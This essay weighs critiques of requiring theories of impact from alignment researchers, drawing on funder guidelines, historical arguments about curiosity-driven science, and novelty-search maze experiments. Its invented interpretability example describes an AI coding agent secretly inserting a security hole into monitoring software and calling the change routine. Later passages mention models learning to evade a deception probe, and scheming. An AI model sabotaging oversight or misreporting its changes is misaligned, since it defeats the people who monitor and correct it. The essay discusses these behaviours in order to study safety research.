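# Critiques of requiring theories of impact from alignment researchers

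## What an impact story is and who asks for one

Alignment research is work meant to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend. The people who pay for this research, or who train and supervise the researchers, often want to know how a project would make advanced AI safer. They ask for an impact story, an explicit account of the steps by which the research would lead to a good outcome. People in the field usually call this a "theory of impact" or a "theory of change", a term borrowed from charities and development agencies. An impact demand is a requirement to give such a story before anyone will fund, supervise or respect the work. Some alignment researchers think these demands do real damage, while others think the field would stray from its goal without them.

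People ask for impact stories partly because alignment research overlaps with capabilities research, which makes AI systems more capable whatever its effect on safety. A technique that gets a model to follow instructions more faithfully also makes a better product. The 2025 Shallow Review of technical AI safety, by the research group Arb Research, lists an agenda that deliberately looks for methods that improve both alignment and capabilities. Arb Research defines AI safety as technical work *intended* to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects. An outsider can't tell from a paper's code and graphs whether the work had that intention, and asking for an impact story is one way to find out.

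### One story, link by link

Here is an invented example from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. A researcher notices that when a language model asserts something it has elsewhere treated as false, a particular pattern appears in its activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers. The researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that reads those numbers, to flag the pattern. The probe does well on a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the real safety goal. Here the task is to identify which of several models a colleague has trained to lie. An AI company then runs the probe on the agents that write its internal code. An agent secretly adds a security hole to the company's monitoring software and describes the change as routine. The probe flags the change and an engineer removes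 it, preventing an attack.

The finding could be spurious, since the pattern may track fiction, role-play, or a topic that happened to be common among the false statements. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which recently adopted a more pragmatic style of research, reports "significant conceptual issues with naive approaches" to detecting deception.

The finding could also be real but the probe too imprecise to use. Suppose the agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are sabotage, and the probe catches nine of them but wrongly flags one in a hundred harmless actions. Engineers would then get about 10,000 false alarms a day along with the nine real ones. The DeepMind team considers interpretability good at qualitative insight but "weak at being complete or precise", and it looks for uses where this weakness is acceptable, such as a lightweight first filter before more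 resource-intensive checks.

Even if a probe is precise, a company has to want to use it, and a second model that reads the first one's written reasoning might catch the same sabotage. Open Philanthropy noted in its 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research that there were few known instances of interpretability outperforming black-box methods. The probe does have the advantage of needing little extra computation, because it reuses what the model already computes. A tool that changed how the company trains its models would be harder to get adopted, and the DeepMind team expects that only significant success would get one into production.

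The remaining links are mostly out of the researcher's hands. An engineer who has seen 10,000 false alarms may dismiss the real one. The company may train its next model until the probe stops flagging it, which may teach the model to hide the pattern while still lying. Another safeguard might have caught the security hole anyway, in which case the research made no difference even though every part of it worked.

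The story has five links: the finding is real, the probe is precise enough, the company adopts it, someone acts on the alarm, and the harm would otherwise have occurred. If each link has a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole story has a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17%. At 50% per link, it is about 3%. A long story can therefore be improbable even when each step sounds reasonable, so a reviewer has good reason to look for the weakest link.

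But that figure covers only one route to a benefit. Ten independent routes with a 3% chance each would give 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about a 26% chance that at least one succeeds. Real routes aren't independent (they all fail if the finding was spurious), so 26% is too high. Still, a researcher could be right to value a finding without knowing which use of it will matter. The DeepMind team allows for this. Besides choosing projects by working backwards from a goal, it supports work in what it calls "robustly useful settings", where it sees several somewhat plausible ways for the results to help.

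### Having a story, stating it, and being paid for it

People who argue about requiring impact stories often conflate three demands. A research lead may want researchers to have a story in mind, a supervisor may want them to be able to state it, and a funder may release money only if convinced by it.

Having a story is the mildest of these. The DeepMind team wants even its open-ended projects to have "at least one somewhat plausible story for how it helps", which the researcher keeps in mind when deciding what to do next. Some people find even this much thinking about impact excessive. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports 17 interviews, held between March 2023 and February 2024, in which safety experts were asked which research direction would reduce existential risk the most and what its theory of change was. A handful of the experts disagreed with the project's goal because they thought people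 in AI safety typically spend too much time on theories of impact already. The sample was small and not representative, so it shows that some senior people hold this view but gives little evidence of how common it is.

Stating the story takes more work because the researcher has to put half-formed judgement into words. Some good researchers do this badly, though colleagues can then point out the step that fails. Once funding depends on the story, the requirement affects which projects exist and rewards applicants for being persuasive, whether or not they are right. Most critiques apply most strongly to this kind of requirement. Tom Barnes, writing as someone who evaluates grant applications, lists "Optimising for p(receive grant) rather than Impact" among applicants' faults. Barnes admits that this fault is tricky, since an applicant who believes in a project has to win the grant before the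 project can do any good.

### Who asks, and in what words

Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, sets the plainest funding condition. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, lists "Theory of change" first among its criteria. Evaluators ask whether a project has a "plausible strategy for reducing the likelihood and/or severity of global catastrophic risks", and whether that strategy justifies the proposed activities. They judge applications as a whole, so a weak story does not necessarily rule one out, but the first round of screening concentrates on the story and the applicant's track record and strategic judgement.

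That call covered governance, including technical governance. For technical safety research, the same funder's 2025 wording was softer: "we may ask you to connect your proposal to these motivations". The motivations were to make AI agents of near-human ability safe and to find methods that would still work on systems far beyond human ability. I think the softer wording is a little misleading, though.

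The funder had already drawn up a list of 21 research areas with those motivations in mind, starring its favourites and setting a high bar for some others. An applicant who picked from the list therefore already had much of an impact story. Applicants with other ideas were at a disadvantage because the funder gave the listed areas priority. It acknowledged that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". One of the areas with a high bar was entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Applicants in that area also had to explain how their agenda would deal with scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers.

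In a call for proposals that closed in May 2026, Schmidt Sciences tells reviewers to look for a "plausible argument for why this will meaningfully reduce risks from frontier AI systems". The call also lists common reasons proposals fail, including vague methods (such as "we will explore…") and not stating what would happen if the project succeeded and what people would learn if it failed.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs several funds. According to its *Grants* page, proposals to one of them, the Challenge Fund, "should demonstrate clear pathways to impact". AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a separate, larger fund, which AISI supports with other governments, companies and philanthropies. That fund offers up to £1 million per project "to advance the field of alignment", but applications have closed.

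Longview, which advises donors and runs its own funds, demands more of projects when it has to explain its grants to thousands of donors. Projects seeking money from its public Emerging Challenges Fund need a "legible theory of change", meaning one that an outsider, such as a grantmaker, can easily understand and judge. The case has to be public and appeal to a wide range of donors, of whom the fund had 2,171 in 2025. Longview also runs private funds for large donors, and it says that private reporting lets it use those for "higher-variance, ambitious, or confidential projects".

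Newcomers learn to write these stories early. MATS, a fellowship that pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors, assigned its summer fellows a research plan. *Research Plan* (2024) gave 40 of 100 points to the theory of change, 40 to planned activities and outputs, and 20 to the threat model, meaning the account of how AI might cause a catastrophe. Graders looked for a reasonable mechanism, stated assumptions, ways the project might fail, and any danger that others could misuse the results. MATS modelled the assignment on what it considered an ideal application to the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds small and speculative projects, and wanted fellows to learn to explain their work "persuasively and tactfully" to funders. The mentor's assessment counted for more than the plan in deciding who continued.

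MATS also tries to measure the skill. Fellows in its winter 2023–24 cohort rated their own improvement in "theory of change construction" at 1.25 points out of 10, close to the 1.35 for research taste, the partly tacit skill of choosing problems and approaches. The programme now tests both skills at different points. Applicants to its empirical track for winter 2027 took assessments of research taste and technical skill, and fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway through, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page.

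The Long-Term Future Fund, which MATS had in mind, is closing. The fund's *Closing the LTFF*, from August 2026, explains that its managers are stepping back from the work. EA Funds, which housed the fund, has opened a Transformative AI Fund in its place. It observes that much early-stage funding "starts from a funder's view of what should exist". The new fund promises to stay open-ended about what it backs, hoping to find projects that nobody thought to request.

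Impact stories appear even where no funding depends on them. Arb Research's Shallow Review gives nearly every agenda an entry headed "Theory of change". Some are a single line, such as breaking a model's activations into basic components and then identifying deception. The entry for the everyday training that companies use to make models behave is mostly a list of assumptions, including that models will find certain kinds of deception hard. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each agenda and concede that they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems".

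### The charges and the reply

Critics say that requiring impact stories favours narrow or fashionable work. Funders can most easily follow a story whose steps they already know, so researchers drift toward problems that funders recognise. One form of this is streetlighting, working where progress is easy to see instead of where the problem lies.

A related complaint is about exploratory research, which is guided by curiosity about a phenomenon and has no application fixed in advance. Focused research starts from an impact story and uses it to choose a problem. Critics say a form designed for focused research screens out exploratory projects, including those that would have produced results nobody knew to ask for.

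Critics also question the honesty of impact stories. Researchers often choose a project because it interests them or suits their skills, and write the impact story afterwards. Critics call this rationalization, and fear that researchers who do it enough come to believe their own stories.

Finally, critics object to the power that requiring impact stories gives funders. If a few funders decide which stories are plausible, their view of how AI will develop shapes the whole field, and a researcher who thinks that view is wrong has to justify their work on its assumptions or go without funding.

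Defenders reply that research nobody examines drifts toward capabilities work, because companies pay for it, toward prestige, because journals and hiring committees reward it, or into irrelevance. On this view, a researcher who cannot name even one way a project could help should at least be worried, especially if advanced AI leaves little time to discover one by accident.

A clean test would require impact stories from a random half of a large group of alignment researchers and compare the two halves' work a decade later. Both sides rely on less direct evidence. Arguments and mathematical models of search can show that pursuing a stated goal sometimes slows discovery, but someone still has to check whether real research meets their assumptions. Histories of inventions include cases in which seemingly useless work proved useful, but usually omit the cases in which it didn't. Statistics on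 grants, patents and reviewers cover far more projects, mostly outside AI. The experience of funders and conferences that required impact statements gives some idea of what researchers write when they have to. Researchers' testimony about taste, cases from alignment, funding records and trials of compromises are more directly relevant, but the cases are few and nobody yet knows how most of the work will turn out.

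## The argument that important results cannot be justified in advance

The oldest objection to impact demands is that nobody could have written an impact story for the most important research before doing it. Scientists were making this point to governments and donors decades before anyone worked on alignment. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever writes an impact story needs the concepts that describe the result.
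2. The deepest research produces concepts that nobody had before.
3. The people doing the deepest research are therefore the least able to write a story at the start, which is when funders ask for it.
4. Much of the benefit of science comes from the deepest research.
5. So a funder who insists on a story will turn away some of the most valuable work, or will receive a story that the applicant made up.

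### Useless knowledge and the jigsaw puzzle

The classic collection of examples is Abraham Flexner's *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939). Flexner, the founding director of the Institute for Advanced Study, asked George Eastman of Kodak to name the most useful worker in science. Eastman named Guglielmo Marconi. Flexner replied that Marconi's share in radio was "practically negligible", because James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the theory in 1865 and Heinrich Hertz had detected the waves in 1887 and 1888, neither with any thought of practical use. Flexner called Marconi "inevitable" and said he had merely added the last technical detail. He didn't ask whether someone else would also have made Maxwell's and Hertz's discoveries.

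Paul Ehrlich is a more relevant example, because someone in authority had to decide whether to let his work continue. As a 17-year-old student in Strasbourg, Ehrlich neglected dissection and covered his desk with spots of coloured dye. When his professor asked what the colours were for, Ehrlich said he was just trying things out, and the professor told him to carry on. His play with dyes led to stains for telling bacteria apart, and by 1939 thousands of hospitals used his technique every day to examine blood. If the professor had required him to describe a pathway to impact, Ehrlich might well have had to stop.

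Flexner accepted that giving researchers freedom would mean supporting some "harmless cranks" and wasting some money. He judged the waste in bacteriology trivial beside the benefits, though he measured neither. He also didn't think usefulness was the real justification for research. He wanted to abolish the word "use" and set the human spirit free. A funder that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe can't fund research for that reason, so alignment researchers can use only his claim that curiosity often turns out to be useful.

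Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher of science, gave a reason to expect this in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He asks the reader to imagine a team assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle in a hurry. If each helper takes a separate share of the pieces, few of them will fit together. If a central authority directs the work, the team will be only as effective as the person in charge. The team does best when the helpers work in sight of one another, because each piece one helper places shows the others what they can do next. Polanyi thought scientists coordinate in the same way, by reading each other's published results and adjusting their choice of problem, so their efforts fit together without anyone planning the whole.

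If this is right, even a researcher with no revolutionary concepts may struggle to write an impact story, because the uses of a result depend on work that other people haven't done yet. But unlike a jigsaw piece, which always belongs to a picture somebody wants, a published alignment result may help capabilities researchers more than anyone else.

Polanyi's main evidence that foresight fails comes from his own experience. In January 1945, he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC panel about the technical uses of relativity. Neither could think of any, although Einstein had published the theory 40 years earlier. Within months, the first atomic bomb exploded. Polanyi adds that Einstein could not have foreseen this, because getting from relativity to the bomb took a dozen or more further major discoveries.

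That seems right about Einstein in 1905. But by January 1945 a large secret project had been working on the bomb for years, so plenty of physicists had seen the use that Polanyi and Russell missed. Even Flexner, who was not a physicist, had written in 1939 that research on the atom had released forces that "may transform human life". An impact story may be fairly easy to write a few decades into a field, even if nobody could write one at the start.

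Flexner thought practical questions were worth asking once scientists had accumulated enough "useless" knowledge. In his view, they had done so by the time Ehrlich found a treatment for syphilis after a persistent search, and Frederick Banting set out to treat diabetes and discovered insulin. Much of the disagreement in alignment is about whether the field has reached that point.

Polanyi still wanted scientists to judge research by whether it was plausible, original and scientifically valuable, and he thought grants should shrink in areas that produced little. He describes a 1947 paper by the distinguished physicist Lord Rayleigh, which reported that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire gave it astonishing amounts of energy. Other physicists ignored the paper even though they couldn't find the mistake, and Polanyi thinks they missed nothing. But he says that without a settled body of expert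 opinion, research stagnates and people build reputations on empty boasts. This is a problem for applying his argument to alignment, a young field whose experts disagree about what progress would look like.

Polanyi also believed that events had refuted central planning. In 1945 the body that distributed government money to British universities asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects. Polanyi helped to write the chemistry list and thought it vague and trivial. A year later the Society sent universities seven main recommendations, one of them for a strong school of analytical chemistry. Nobody mentioned it to Polanyi, who was then a professor of chemistry at Manchester. He concluded that a central authority cannot improve on scientists' own choices. But the universities seem to have ignored the advice, so the episode doesn't show what would have happened if they had followed it.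 Coefficient Giving's list of 21 research areas is harder to ignore because funding is attached to it.

Finally, Polanyi conceded that scientists may willingly turn to tasks of public interest in an emergency. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years could accept nearly everything else he wrote and still ask alignment researchers for theories of impact.

### Weinberg's case for asking

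Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thought scientists had to explain what their work was for because the public paid for it. US government spending on research and development had risen from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962, and it could not keep growing at that rate. If scientists refused to choose between fields, congressional committees and budget officials would choose for them.

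Weinberg's *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (1963) uses internal criteria, which are whether a field is ripe for progress and whether its researchers are competent, and external criteria, which concern why anyone should pursue the field at all. Only experts can judge the internal criteria, but experts in a field share its enthusiasms, and on their panels "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same". Weinberg therefore gave more weight to the external criteria. Research has technological merit if a worthwhile technology needs it, social merit if it serves human welfare, and scientific merit if it illuminates neighbouring fields, most of all if those fields cannot progress without it.

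Weinberg knew that uses sometimes turn up unexpectedly, as with the laser, whose principle physicists discovered before anyone knew what to do with it. But he considered such cases "the exception, not the rule", and thought people could relate most basic research in large technical programmes to a practical end, at least crudely. Like Flexner, he gave examples but did not count how often such cases occur.

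Weinberg did make some forecasts, however, and after 60 years they can be checked. He gave molecular biology top marks and correctly expected it to help with cancer, birth defects and viral diseases. He also wanted strong support for nuclear energy, his own field, though he admitted he was biased. He thought a modest effort could produce, within 10 to 15 years, reactors able to tap enough uranium and thorium to last for millions of years. Reactors of that type still supply almost none of the world's energy.

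High-energy physics, the study of subatomic particles, did badly on Weinberg's criteria. He put its direct value to technology and human welfare at "essentially nil", though he credited it with useful by-products such as very fast electronics. In 1989 Tim Berners-Lee proposed what became the World Wide Web at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, to help its scientists share information. The web didn't depend on particle physics, so Weinberg's rating may have been right, but a funder who relied on it would have missed the laboratory's most valuable product. Three forecasts are too few to show whether asking about usefulness works, but they do suggest that people are bad at judging their own field's prospects, which applicants have to do when they write impact stories.

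The low grade annoyed Victor Weisskopf, CERN's director-general. In *Two Open Letters* (1964), he and Weinberg argued over what relativity implies for research funding. Weisskopf pointed out that most scientists rarely needed relativity in their work, yet its insight into space and time would have justified even more effort than the world was then spending on high-energy physics. Weinberg answered that relativity was "a cheap discovery" and said he had no quarrel with cheap discoveries.

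That answer covers many of Flexner's examples. Ehrlich needed a desk and some dyes, and a funder could support many researchers like him for the price of one particle accelerator. On this view, the more a project costs, the stronger its case for impact should be. But Weinberg worried less about the money that high-energy physics used than about the brilliant people it kept from other work. If good alignment researchers are scarce, the same concern applies to any project that occupies one, including the many theoretical projects that cost little beyond salaries.

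Weinberg was also comparing whole fields. The purpose of molecular biology is much easier to explain than the purpose of a particular experiment in it. Someone could agree with him and still think it a mistake to demand a separate theory of impact for every project.

### Cannonballs, embedded agents and theorems

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, did much of the early theoretical work on alignment, and people often asked it how its mathematics would make any real AI system safer. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky answered with a fictional dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018). The characters want to send a rocket to the Moon but don't understand how objects move in space. Some researchers are studying how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever, and a sceptic objects that nobody plans to travel by cannonball. The researchers reply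 that they are trying to become less confused about motion, and that nobody will know where to point the rocket until they do.

The dialogue shows how a problem with no direct use can still be the right one to work on. It is persuasive partly because the reader already knows about orbits. A funder in that world would have no way to tell the cannonball project from another abstract project that would lead to nothing useful.

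In the same year, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski finished a series on embedded agency, the problem of how to describe an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. The last part, MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities*, mostly avoids drawing "direct lines between research problems and specific AI failure modes". Garrabrant and Demski don't expect future AI systems to be written in second-order logic, for instance. They present the problems as intellectual puzzles, and think curiosity is practically useful because it encourages people to recheck their assumptions. People who think only about impact, they argue, are tempted to rely on shaky premises to reach a conclusion sooner.

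But they also say that curiosity isn't the ultimate reason for choosing these problems, and they give a short impact story. They argue that today's basic concepts of agency are wrong and that developers who build powerful AI with them will be in a bad position. They also argue that ordinary capabilities research probably won't fix these concepts along the way, since evolution produced human brains by brute-force search without understanding anything. This is very close to Weinberg's criterion of scientific merit, because on their account other work is stuck for lack of the missing knowledge.

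Because MIRI has explained how its research could help, people can argue with that explanation. For example, if brute-force search can produce minds without relying on good concepts of agency, companies may build powerful AI the same way and never use the better concepts that MIRI hopes to supply. A reviewer could raise this objection without knowing how any particular theorem would be applied.

Dovetail, a research group working on agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason), tries to fill in more of the middle. *How theory can help AI safety* concedes that it is very hard to see how a paper on category theory would change what programmers at OpenAI type. The group nevertheless considers it crucial for researchers to have some story that runs all the way to application, even if they steer by something else from day to day. It describes several kinds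 of help that a theory can give:

- It can let engineers calculate an answer directly, as Newton's mechanics does for the path of a projectile.
- It can show that something is possible. Alan Turing proved that a single machine could perform any calculation that any other computer could.
- It can show that something is impractical. Chaos theory gives strong grounds for not trying to forecast the weather a month ahead.
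- It can describe behaviour in general terms. Programmers avoid an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the input, without working out how many seconds it would take.

Dovetail mostly expects results of the last kind, such as a theorem that some type of outcome becomes exponentially unlikely. It also hopes to learn what sort of future to expect from an AI that pursues a slightly wrong version of human values. Many beliefs about AI risk depend on the answer, and nobody has proved a theorem about it.

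This weakens the first premise of the argument. Dovetail doesn't yet have the concepts it is looking for, but it can already say what kind of answer they might provide and who would act differently as a result. The group uses Polanyi's example to make the opposite point. In its account, Einstein's equation for mass and energy suggested early on that matter held enormous amounts of energy, which gave physicists a reason to keep studying radioactivity. They could have written a rough impact story for that work long before anyone could describe a bomb. But Dovetail's historical examples are also all successes, so they show that theory can help in these ways, but not how often it does.

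### Newton, Darwin and a ten-year deadline

Google DeepMind's interpretability team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and says that basic science without clear milestones "feels like fumbling in the dark". This is partly because advanced AI may arrive soon. But even if human-level AI were 20 years away, the team would expect research with regular feedback to progress faster, because long-term goals generally break down into shorter steps.

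In December 2025 Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, replied that this way of thinking steers people away from important scientific contributions. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world, then trying to do so before inventing them, and finally considering only plans that would work within ten years. He called this a provocative version of his view.

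Newton is not the best example. Dovetail mentions that the *Principia* contains calculations of tides, drag and the paths of projectiles. Alan Waterman, in *The Changing Environment of Science* (1965), a presidential address to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, adds that Newton gave serious attention to navigation. Waterman thought that nobody could predict or plan for the greatest discoveries, but he credited practical demands with much important progress in science itself. Newton could not have foreseen satellites, but he could easily have named one plausible use for a theory of motion, though Darwin would have had a harder time. But the DeepMind team asks for more than a plausible use. It wants researchers on exploratory projects to set themselves a time limit (its own target is two weeks, though it expects the best length to vary), then find a proxy task that tests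 what they think they have learned, and move on if they can't find one. Ngo's objection is stronger against such a time limit than against a request for one plausible use.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected to a broader claim in the same comment, that whole areas of AI safety had stopped trying to solve the problem. Shah thought that the "vast, vast majority" of the world's progress is incremental, and that reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, or restricting what an untrusted model can do, might be what prevents a catastrophe. He therefore thought that a lot of such work could solve the problem, though not necessarily in a way that anyone could confirm in advance. He added that the incremental work Ngo called engineering includes much of what most people would call science.

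Ngo then withdrew some of his wording. He believes that research has to aim at something principled to be *reliably* good, but not that everyone will die unless someone works out the fundamental nature of intelligence. He was fairly sure only about agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability. He couldn't tell whether most other work, including almost all governance work, was helping, doing harm or making no difference. So for Ngo, impact stories are a poor guide even when researchers can write them.

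Shah found this hard to square with Ngo's estimate that the chance of catastrophe is below 50%. If the outcome is in real doubt, many kinds of ordinary work should be able to improve the odds. The two views could be reconciled if people had almost no ability to tell which actions are improvements, but Shah doubted that many people believe that. He thought any part of AI safety, including the more scientific parts, had at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but he still expected the work as a whole to reduce risk substantially.

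Much therefore depends on how well people can judge the effects of their own work, and the thread contains little evidence about that. If they judge badly, asking them for impact stories won't help much. But Ngo's confidence in agent foundations and interpretability would then need a defence too, because it is also a judgement about what research will achieve.

Another commenter worried that curiosity had helped create the danger alignment researchers are trying to avert, since it was probably the main driver of AI progress until commercial motives took over in the last few years. The commenter hesitated to encourage even safety researchers to follow their curiosity, and suspected that some of the commenter's own past interests, such as early cryptocurrency, had done more harm than good. Ngo answered that AI researchers in the first decades were trying to understand cognition, but that the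 field set this aside when it began building ever larger neural networks and chasing results that were easier to measure. He admitted that it is easy to fit such an explanation to events afterwards.

Even if Ngo is right about the history, curiosity-driven research could still do harm. If nobody can foresee its benefits, nobody can foresee all its harms either, and in AI the harms could be very large. Flexner described how innocent curiosity about carbon compounds led to nitroglycerine, and said scientists were no more to blame for explosives in war than for an earthquake. That may be fair to the chemists, but it doesn't reassure a funder whose purpose is to reduce a danger.

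### From some great work to the average project

Even if the historical examples are all sound, and some of the greatest discoveries began without an impact story, it doesn't follow that projects without one do better on average. If, for example, 9 of 900 projects without a story and 3 of 100 projects with one led to breakthroughs, three-quarters of the breakthroughs would come from projects without a story. But projects with a story would be three times as likely to succeed (3% against 1%).

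Critics can reply that some breakthroughs are worth more than others. If breakthroughs from projects without a story are worth more than three times as much as the rest, those projects are the better bet despite their lower success rate. Maxwell's equations may well be worth a thousand ordinary inventions, but a list of famous discoveries can't show that projects without a story are worth more on average, because the average covers all 900 of them, including the 891 that nobody remembers.

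The delays also matter. It took more than 20 years to get from Maxwell's theory to Hertz's experiment, and 40 to get from relativity to the atomic bomb. A funder who thinks the important decisions about AI will come within ten years should discount benefits that arrive after that, however large they are.

A funder who stops asking for impact stories still has to turn most applicants down. Polanyi thought funders should choose the most distinguished candidates and let them pick their own problems. He pointed to the chair of physics at Manchester, which went in turn to Arthur Schuster, Ernest Rutherford, Lawrence Bragg and Patrick Blackett, each working in what was then a rare branch of the subject. But this only works when some candidates have already distinguished themselves, and many applicants for alignment funding are at the start of their careers.

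## Models of search: when following a goal slows discovery

Lists of famous discoveries leave out the projects that failed. Computer scientists can avoid this problem by running a search program many times and counting the failures along with the successes. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley ran well-known experiments of this kind, in which a program that rewarded progress towards a goal almost never reached it, while a program that ignored the goal reached it nearly every time. They later argued that science funders also rely too much on goals.

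### Robots in a maze

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, simulated a robot that had to drive from one point in a maze to another within a fixed time. The robot sensed nearby walls and the direction of its destination, and a small neural network used those readings to steer. An evolutionary algorithm searched for a network that steered well. It started with simple networks, scored each one, copied the high scorers with random changes, and repeated this many times.

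The algorithm usually scores a robot by how close it ends up to its destination. This works well in an open field, but a deceptive maze has dead ends that lead towards the destination, so a robot stuck in one of them scores highly. A robot that starts on the right route may first have to drive away from the destination, so it scores worse and the algorithm discards it.

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, keeps the algorithm but changes the score:

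1. The program notes where a robot ends up.
2. It compares that spot with the spots where the rest of the current population ended up, and with an archive of earlier ones.
3. The robot's score is the average distance (squared, in this experiment) to the *k* nearest of those spots, where the experimenters choose *k*. A robot that ends up far from all the others scores highly.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the spot goes into the archive for good, so later robots gain little by returning there.
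5. The program copies the high scorers with random changes, as before.

At first, a robot can score well by crashing into a wall that no other robot has hit. Once the archive contains many crashes, a robot has to get past the walls to end up somewhere new. The program checks whether each robot has reached the destination so that the search can stop, but the destination never affects the score.

Lehman and Stanley also tried copying robots at random. The table shows how many runs of each method solved the maze.

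| Maze | Rewarding progress | Rewarding novelty | Copying at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard (more deceptive) | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

Even on the medium maze, novelty search was about three times as fast as rewarding progress, needing 18,000 robots on average compared with 56,000. On the hard maze, rewarding progress was no better than choosing at random.

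Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) used three mazes, with 50 runs on each. Rewarding progress solved the easiest maze every time but never solved the other two, while novelty search solved the third maze in 14 runs. In the most deceptive maze in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), rewarding progress failed in all 100 runs and novelty search succeeded in 48. Novelty search does much better in deceptive mazes, but it often fails when they are hard enough.

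### From mazes to funding panels

Stanley and Lehman then wrote *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a book for a general audience. They argue that nearly all ambitious goals are deceptive, because the steps that lead to a great invention don't look like it. Early electronic computers used vacuum tubes, for example, but nobody developed vacuum tubes in order to build a computer.

They had also seen this happen on Picbreeder, a website where visitors "bred" pictures by choosing one and getting slightly altered copies of it. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 130*, Stanley recalls that people found almost all the interesting pictures, including a skull, while they weren't looking for them. When his team had an algorithm breed towards a chosen picture, it succeeded only with very simple ones. Rutt points out that people have also built computers from gears and relays, so vacuum tubes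 were only one of several routes. Stanley replies that the other routes would almost all be counterintuitive too. That is plausible, but harder to check than a result from a maze.

On research funding, the book mainly criticises consensus. A panel that funds the projects with the best average score will tend to pick work that nobody dislikes, and Stanley and Lehman would like some of the money to go to projects that experts sharply disagree about. They also doubt that a moderately important result usually leads to a very important one. In a passage quoted in FoAM's *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a page of reading notes, they call importance "just another broken objective compass". They still think goals make sense when the solution is only one step away, and they say nobody is proposing to fund only projects that divide experts.

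By that standard, much alignment research could keep its goals. Getting a monitor to catch more sabotage by today's AI agents looks like a modest goal, but aligning a system far more capable than any human does not. Someone who thinks work on modest goals will be enough has little reason to worry that following a goal will mislead the search.

An impact story also differs from a robot's score, which depends only on where the robot stops. The algorithm therefore can't plan a detour as a person can. The researchers in MIRI's rocket dialogue know that their cannonballs look useless and can explain why that work has to come first. The maze results are therefore better evidence against judging every project by its progress on a fixed measure, such as a proxy task, than against asking for impact stories. For example, a company that trains a model until a lie-detecting probe stops flagging it may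 improve its score without making the model more honest, just as a robot can score well in a dead end.

Critics can still argue that reviewers must believe in a detour before funding it, and that they will find the shortest route easiest to believe in. That seems right, but maze experiments can't test it because it is a claim about reviewers.

### What the mazes leave out

Trials in a simulation take very few resources. Novelty search tested about 35,000 robots on average before solving the hard maze. A field that finished 1,000 projects a year would need 35 years to make as many attempts. Stanley said in the interview that novelty search needs spare resources because it may find nothing of interest. Rutt added that it suits problems where people can run experiments in parallel with few resources.

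The space of possible results was also small. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, because robots could score well by driving in slightly different directions through the empty space outside. There are likewise endless ways for a paper to be new without being useful. But rewarding progress toward the goal did no better in this maze, so the result doesn't support going back to goals.

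Even in the closed maze, the experimenters helped the program by deciding what counted as new. They scored robots on where they ended up because reaching a place was the point of the task. The program still worked well when it distinguished only a few large regions of the maze, but it succeeded in just 11 of 40 runs when it counted robots as different only if they ended up at different distances from the destination. A funder who wanted to reward novelty in alignment would have to decide which differences between projects matter, and that would probably require some idea of how the research might help.

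Alignment researchers don't have an agreed test for whether they've solved their problem, whereas anyone can see when a robot has reached its destination. A robot that gets lost also does no harm, but a surprising discovery about neural networks might make AI more capable before anyone knows how to make it safe.

Finally, Stanley says that novelty search is not a way to solve a specific problem chosen in advance. Searchers who follow what interests them may find something valuable, but they can't choose what it will be. A university might accept that, but a funder whose purpose is to prevent an AI catastrophe needs research that addresses that problem.

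A 1997 proof by David Wolpert and William Macready is another reason not to generalise too far. It shows that no search method is better than any other when results are averaged over all possible problems. Novelty search does well in Lehman and Stanley's mazes because they designed the mazes to be deceptive, so that heading straight for the goal leads to dead ends. Its success there doesn't show whether alignment research is deceptive in the same way.

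### Trying something new or using what works

Computer scientists call a more general version of this choice the explore-exploit trade-off. You can exploit by continuing to do what has worked so far, or explore by trying something that looks worse now but might turn out better.

Exploring is more worthwhile when there is more time left to use what you find. Suppose a laboratory has a method that yields six useful results a year, and a new method is equally likely to yield two or eight. The new method's expected yield is five, so trying it for a year means one fewer result on average. If it turns out to be better, the laboratory gains two results in every later year, and if not, it can go back to the old method. The average gain is therefore one result for each later year. This equals the expected loss if one year remains after the trial, and exceeds it if more remain.

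Impact stories complicate this because they are easier to judge for some projects than for others. Bjerke, Ottaviani and Oxley (2022) note in *Funding Science in an Uncertain World* that nobody can know whether years of research will lead to a discovery, whether other scientists will see its significance, or whether it will have important applications. All three are usually more uncertain for exploratory research.

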